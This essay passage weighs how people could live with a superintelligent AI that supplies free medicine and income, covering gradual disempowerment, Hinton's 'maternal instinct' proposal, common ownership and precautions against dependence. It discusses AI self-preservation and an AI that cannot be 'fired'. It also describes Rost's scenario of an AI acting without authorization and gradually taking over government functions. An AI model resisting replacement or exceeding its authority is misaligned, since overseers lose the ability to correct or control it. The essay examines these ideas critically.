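A superintelligent AI might not need people for anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function, and that this dependence may protect people even more than voting does. It also argues that people could lose this protection without any AI trying to seize power.

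States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators have had to keep many of their subjects alive and cooperative. Companies have had to please customers, who mostly earned their money by working. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their wages, governments can fund themselves with taxes from AI companies, and automated police need not sympathize with a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably on state payments or investments but have less and less say over what the economy produces, from absolute disempowerment, in which people may struggle to feed themselves because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

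The country with the free medicine could easily slide into relative disempowerment. Its ministers no longer depend on anyone's income tax. If nurses go on strike over the closure of a hospital, machines can take their shifts the same afternoon. Nobody has become poorer, and the AI may be as kind as ever, but the nurses can no longer put pressure on ministers by striking.

The evidence for this comes largely from "rentier states", which get much of their revenue from oil or similar sources. Because they rely less on taxes, they can be less responsive to their citizens. Applying this to AI is an analogy, and oil has not had the same effect everywhere. Norway was a democracy before it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norway still needs workers and taxpayers, so it isn't evidence of what happens to a state that needs neither.

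*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Pensioners might also seem to be a counterexample to the prediction, because most no longer work and yet politicians court their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in a society that still runs on human work, much of it done by their own children.

### Being glad of a superior

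Sparrow would avoid these problems by not building the AI. People who expect somebody to build it anyway have suggested several ways of living with it, and the simplest is to enjoy being looked after. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time".

Luck gives a more serious argument by putting God in the place of the AI. God, as the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes him, could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overrule him. If Sparrow's argument works, people should hope that no such God exists. Yet many people, including some unbelievers, would be glad to learn that such a God exists. Luck suggests that people should want optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while a good superior can still step in when it is right to do so.

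Parents offer a human parallel. Luck cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that society could not take away parents' power to harm their children without sacrificing more important things, such as intimacy and adequate care. Children are better off with loving parents who dominate them than without them.

The main difficulty is knowing whether the more powerful party is good. Swinburne reasons that a being who knows everything and is free of irrational influences will always do what is best. Nobody has an equally direct argument that a machine whose goals come from training will be good. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would deserve its power. He claims only that the loss of freedom would not by itself make a good AI unwelcome.

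As Hobbes and Nadler would expect, people who accepted the AI's higher rank might not resent its help, but the arrangement could still be bad for them. For example, citizens who had grown up with the free medicine might adore the AI but not know how to run a hospital.

### A share of common property

AI systems learned from what people wrote, so citizens could claim the medicine and money these systems provide as what Ferguson calls a rightful share, without being kept like pets.

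People who run AI companies have made similar proposals. In a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that large American companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year, and that landowners pay it 2.5 percent of the value of their land. The fund would distribute cash and shares to all adult citizens every year. In October 2025, Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among policies governments might consider if AI disrupted the economy quickly.

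Alaska's dividend is the best evidence that such a scheme can work, but Alaskans can still earn a living. In a country without jobs, people who got $30,000 a year would depend on it completely, and nobody has tried that on a national scale. Equal shares would not suit medicine, so citizens could own the supply jointly and let doctors allocate it by need.

The larger problem is enforcing the claim to a rightful share. Kulveit and colleagues think people could receive a basic income, or even own capital, and still lose influence over the economy. If a superintelligent AI respected their ownership only because it chose to, they would depend on its goodwill as much as if the money were a gift. A rightful share protects people most when the AI can produce great wealth but cannot defy a court.

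Common ownership also becomes harder to defend if the AI has interests of its own. People who owned everything such an AI produced would resemble slaveholders more than shareholders. They might have to let it keep part of what it produces, which would make it their partner rather than their property.

### An heir that supports its makers

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec called future intelligent machines our "mind children". He later suggested that people might retire comfortably by creating machines to support them, as grown children sometimes support elderly parents. On this view, the AI's medicine resembles the help a daughter gives the father who spent twenty years raising her.

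This picture is attractive because people gave first. They would be givers as well as receivers, and Kant would say that the AI could never fully repay them. They might also find it easier to accept help from an heir than from a stranger, because they could take some pride in what the heir had become.

But even if an AI could owe its makers something, most people in the country had no part in building it, and a girl born there twenty years from now will not even have written anything it learned from. People also could not enforce the debt, since a tribunal like Singapore's could hardly make a superintelligent AI pay its makers an allowance.

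An heir also eventually replaces the parents. Moravec expected the machines to support people only for a while before humanity faded away, which offers little reassurance to someone who needs insulin. The model also rests on an analogy with human families. People know a good deal about why human children help their parents, but have no evidence that a machine would feel attached to a species because that species had built it.

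### A mother nobody can fire

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, thinks AI should be like a parent to people. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". He said the only model of a more intelligent being under the control of a less intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby".

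Hinton expects any intelligent agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he doubts that people can keep a superintelligent AI submissive. His best argument is that a caring AI would want to go on caring. It might be able to remove its maternal instinct, but most such AIs would keep it because they would see that people might die without it. This argument addresses Sparrow's fear that people's luck might run out. However, EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that Hinton later questioned, in October 2026, whether the instinct could last in systems that rewrite their own code.

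Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, finds the image sexist because it treats self-sacrifice as natural for women. Hinton, whom she quotes, prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". He meant this as a recommendation, but it is what worries Sparrow. Boran prefers governance and accountability. She cites computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who publicly disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

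The philosopher Paul Thagard, whom Boran also cites, objects that maternal care depends on body chemistry and brain mechanisms that computers lack. This does not refute Hinton, since a machine might become caring in some other way. But it shows how much the model relies on analogy, because the strong evidence that mothers look after babies all comes from animals that evolved to do so.

A baby also has only narrow control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but it can't choose its own doctor or stop her from moving to another city. Gheaus defends parents' power over people who cannot yet run their own lives, and Luck is careful not to say the same about adults. Babies grow up, and a good mother prepares her child to manage without her. An AI that copied this side of motherhood would teach the country's chemists to make its medicines and encourage them to argue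 with it.

### Leaving something for people to do

Chemistry lessons would be more than a hobby only if chemists still had something useful to do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would give life a purpose in a "solved world", where machines can do everything practical better than people. He thinks the loss of jobs is the easier problem, because people could turn to leisure. But many leisure activities also serve a practical purpose, which machines could make unnecessary. Someone who runs to stay fit has less reason to run if a pill has the same effect.

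Bostrom suggests that people could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole with a club instead of carrying it there. Other purposes might remain real because of people's traditions and ties to one another. For example, mourners may still want to hear a eulogy from the dead man's brother, even if a machine could write a better one.

People who think we should give something back to the AI itself can cite an online experiment with 295 participants, reported in *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). A chatbot called Chati told most participants that it was developing a messaging app, and asked them five questions about what they liked and what was missing from the apps they used. A control group of 36 skipped this part. All participants rated their mood, self-esteem and loneliness before and after.

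The helpers' loneliness fell by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.16 in the control group. Helping alone did not significantly change mood or self-esteem. But positive feelings rose by 0.18 points among helpers whom Chati told they were free to skip the questions, and fell by 0.20 among those without this choice. Explaining how people's answers would improve the app had a similar effect, with a rise of 0.17 points compared with a fall of 0.18 among those who got no explanation. A friendly chat about music and movies beforehand did not increase the benefits.

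These results are weaker than they look. The researchers excluded 93 people who declined to help, most of whom had presumably been told that helping was optional. The remaining volunteers were therefore probably keener than the people who had no choice, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups. The helpers also spent longer than the control group talking to a chatbot that took an interest in their habits, so the conversation rather than the helping may have made them feel less lonely. The session took only 15 to 20 minutes, so the study is no evidence about years of living with an AI that hardly needs anyone.

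Zhu and colleagues warn designers not to invent needs for an AI, since people may lose trust in it when they find out. But Chati's app seems to have been a cover story, so the experiment suggests that people can feel better after helping a machine that doesn't need their help. An AI that wanted to keep five million people happy could give them pretend jobs, as a father lets his two-year-old "help" with a cake. The child is delighted, but an adult who learned the job was pretend would have good reason to feel humiliated.

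People could still make some real contributions. Patients can report how a drug makes them feel. Citizens can decide whether to spend spare money on hospices or playgrounds, and they can tell the AI when they think it is wrong, which is how Seneca suggested repaying kings. Even if the AI could predict their vote perfectly, that wouldn't give it the authority to skip the election. Rost notes that communities can reasonably prefer to govern themselves even when a more capable authority would get better results. In one of Conitzer's stories, humans have given up consulting the ants, and a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. People who stopped voting because the AI already knew the result would be moving toward a similar arrangement.

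Such contributions could keep people capable and involved, but they give people little bargaining power unless the AI needs the contributions, as Carl needed Anna's bookkeeping.

### If the medicine stopped

The models give different answers to practical questions about the free medicine and income:

| How people see the AI | Who may refuse its help? | Who decides what it provides? | What do people give back? | What can they do if it stops? |
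|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a superior | Patients, for as long as it lets them | The AI | Thanks | Ask it to start again |
| As common property | Anyone may leave a share unclaimed | Citizens, by law | Nothing, though owners must look after the fund | Go to court, if the AI obeys courts |
| As an heir | Its makers, as a parent may turn down a child's help | The AI, more and more as its makers age | They gave first, and can offer affection | Reproach it |
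| As a mother | Nobody it considers too immature to choose | The AI, for their good | Affection | Very little, unless it has taught them to manage |
| As a partner that needs contributions | Anyone may decline to receive or to help | People and the AI, each in some areas | Work, judgment and honest criticism | Use the skills they have kept, or withhold their work if the AI needs it |

The country can borrow from more than one row. It could give citizens a legal claim to the income and medicine, so that nobody has to please the AI to get them. It could also keep two years' supply of essential drugs, maintain a factory that people can run, and use several AIs from different makers. These precautions have better support than most claims about life with a superintelligence, because researchers have studied this kind of dependence among humans, including in Blau's work on suppliers and in studies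 of hunter-gatherer camps.

The precautions might require some patients to accept worse care than the AI could give, because doctors can't keep their skills if they never treat anyone. Surgeons could do much of their practice in simulations, but voters would still have to pay for hospitals that seemed unnecessary in ordinary years.

Voters would probably also want to give the AI more to do. Rost describes how this could happen without any seizure of power. A parliament that is pleased with the free medicine asks the AI to run the hospitals. When an epidemic comes, the AI closes the borders without authorization, saves thousands of lives and receives permission afterwards. Since public health depends on housing and food, it then takes charge of those too. Each step may be sensible and popular, but after twenty years parliament has little left to decide.

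Such a country could still be grateful to an AI that cared about people, without owing it obedience. A decent benefactor would not object to the emergency factory. If the AI objected, or made itself harder to replace each year, people would have reason to doubt its goodwill while they could still act on that doubt.

A factory and two years' supply of insulin would not protect people from an AI that could outwit the whole country. Sparrow's argument still holds in that case, and people would have to rely on the AI's motives, on limits built into it, or on other AIs. If they do not want to live on those terms, they have to refuse the AI before anyone builds it.
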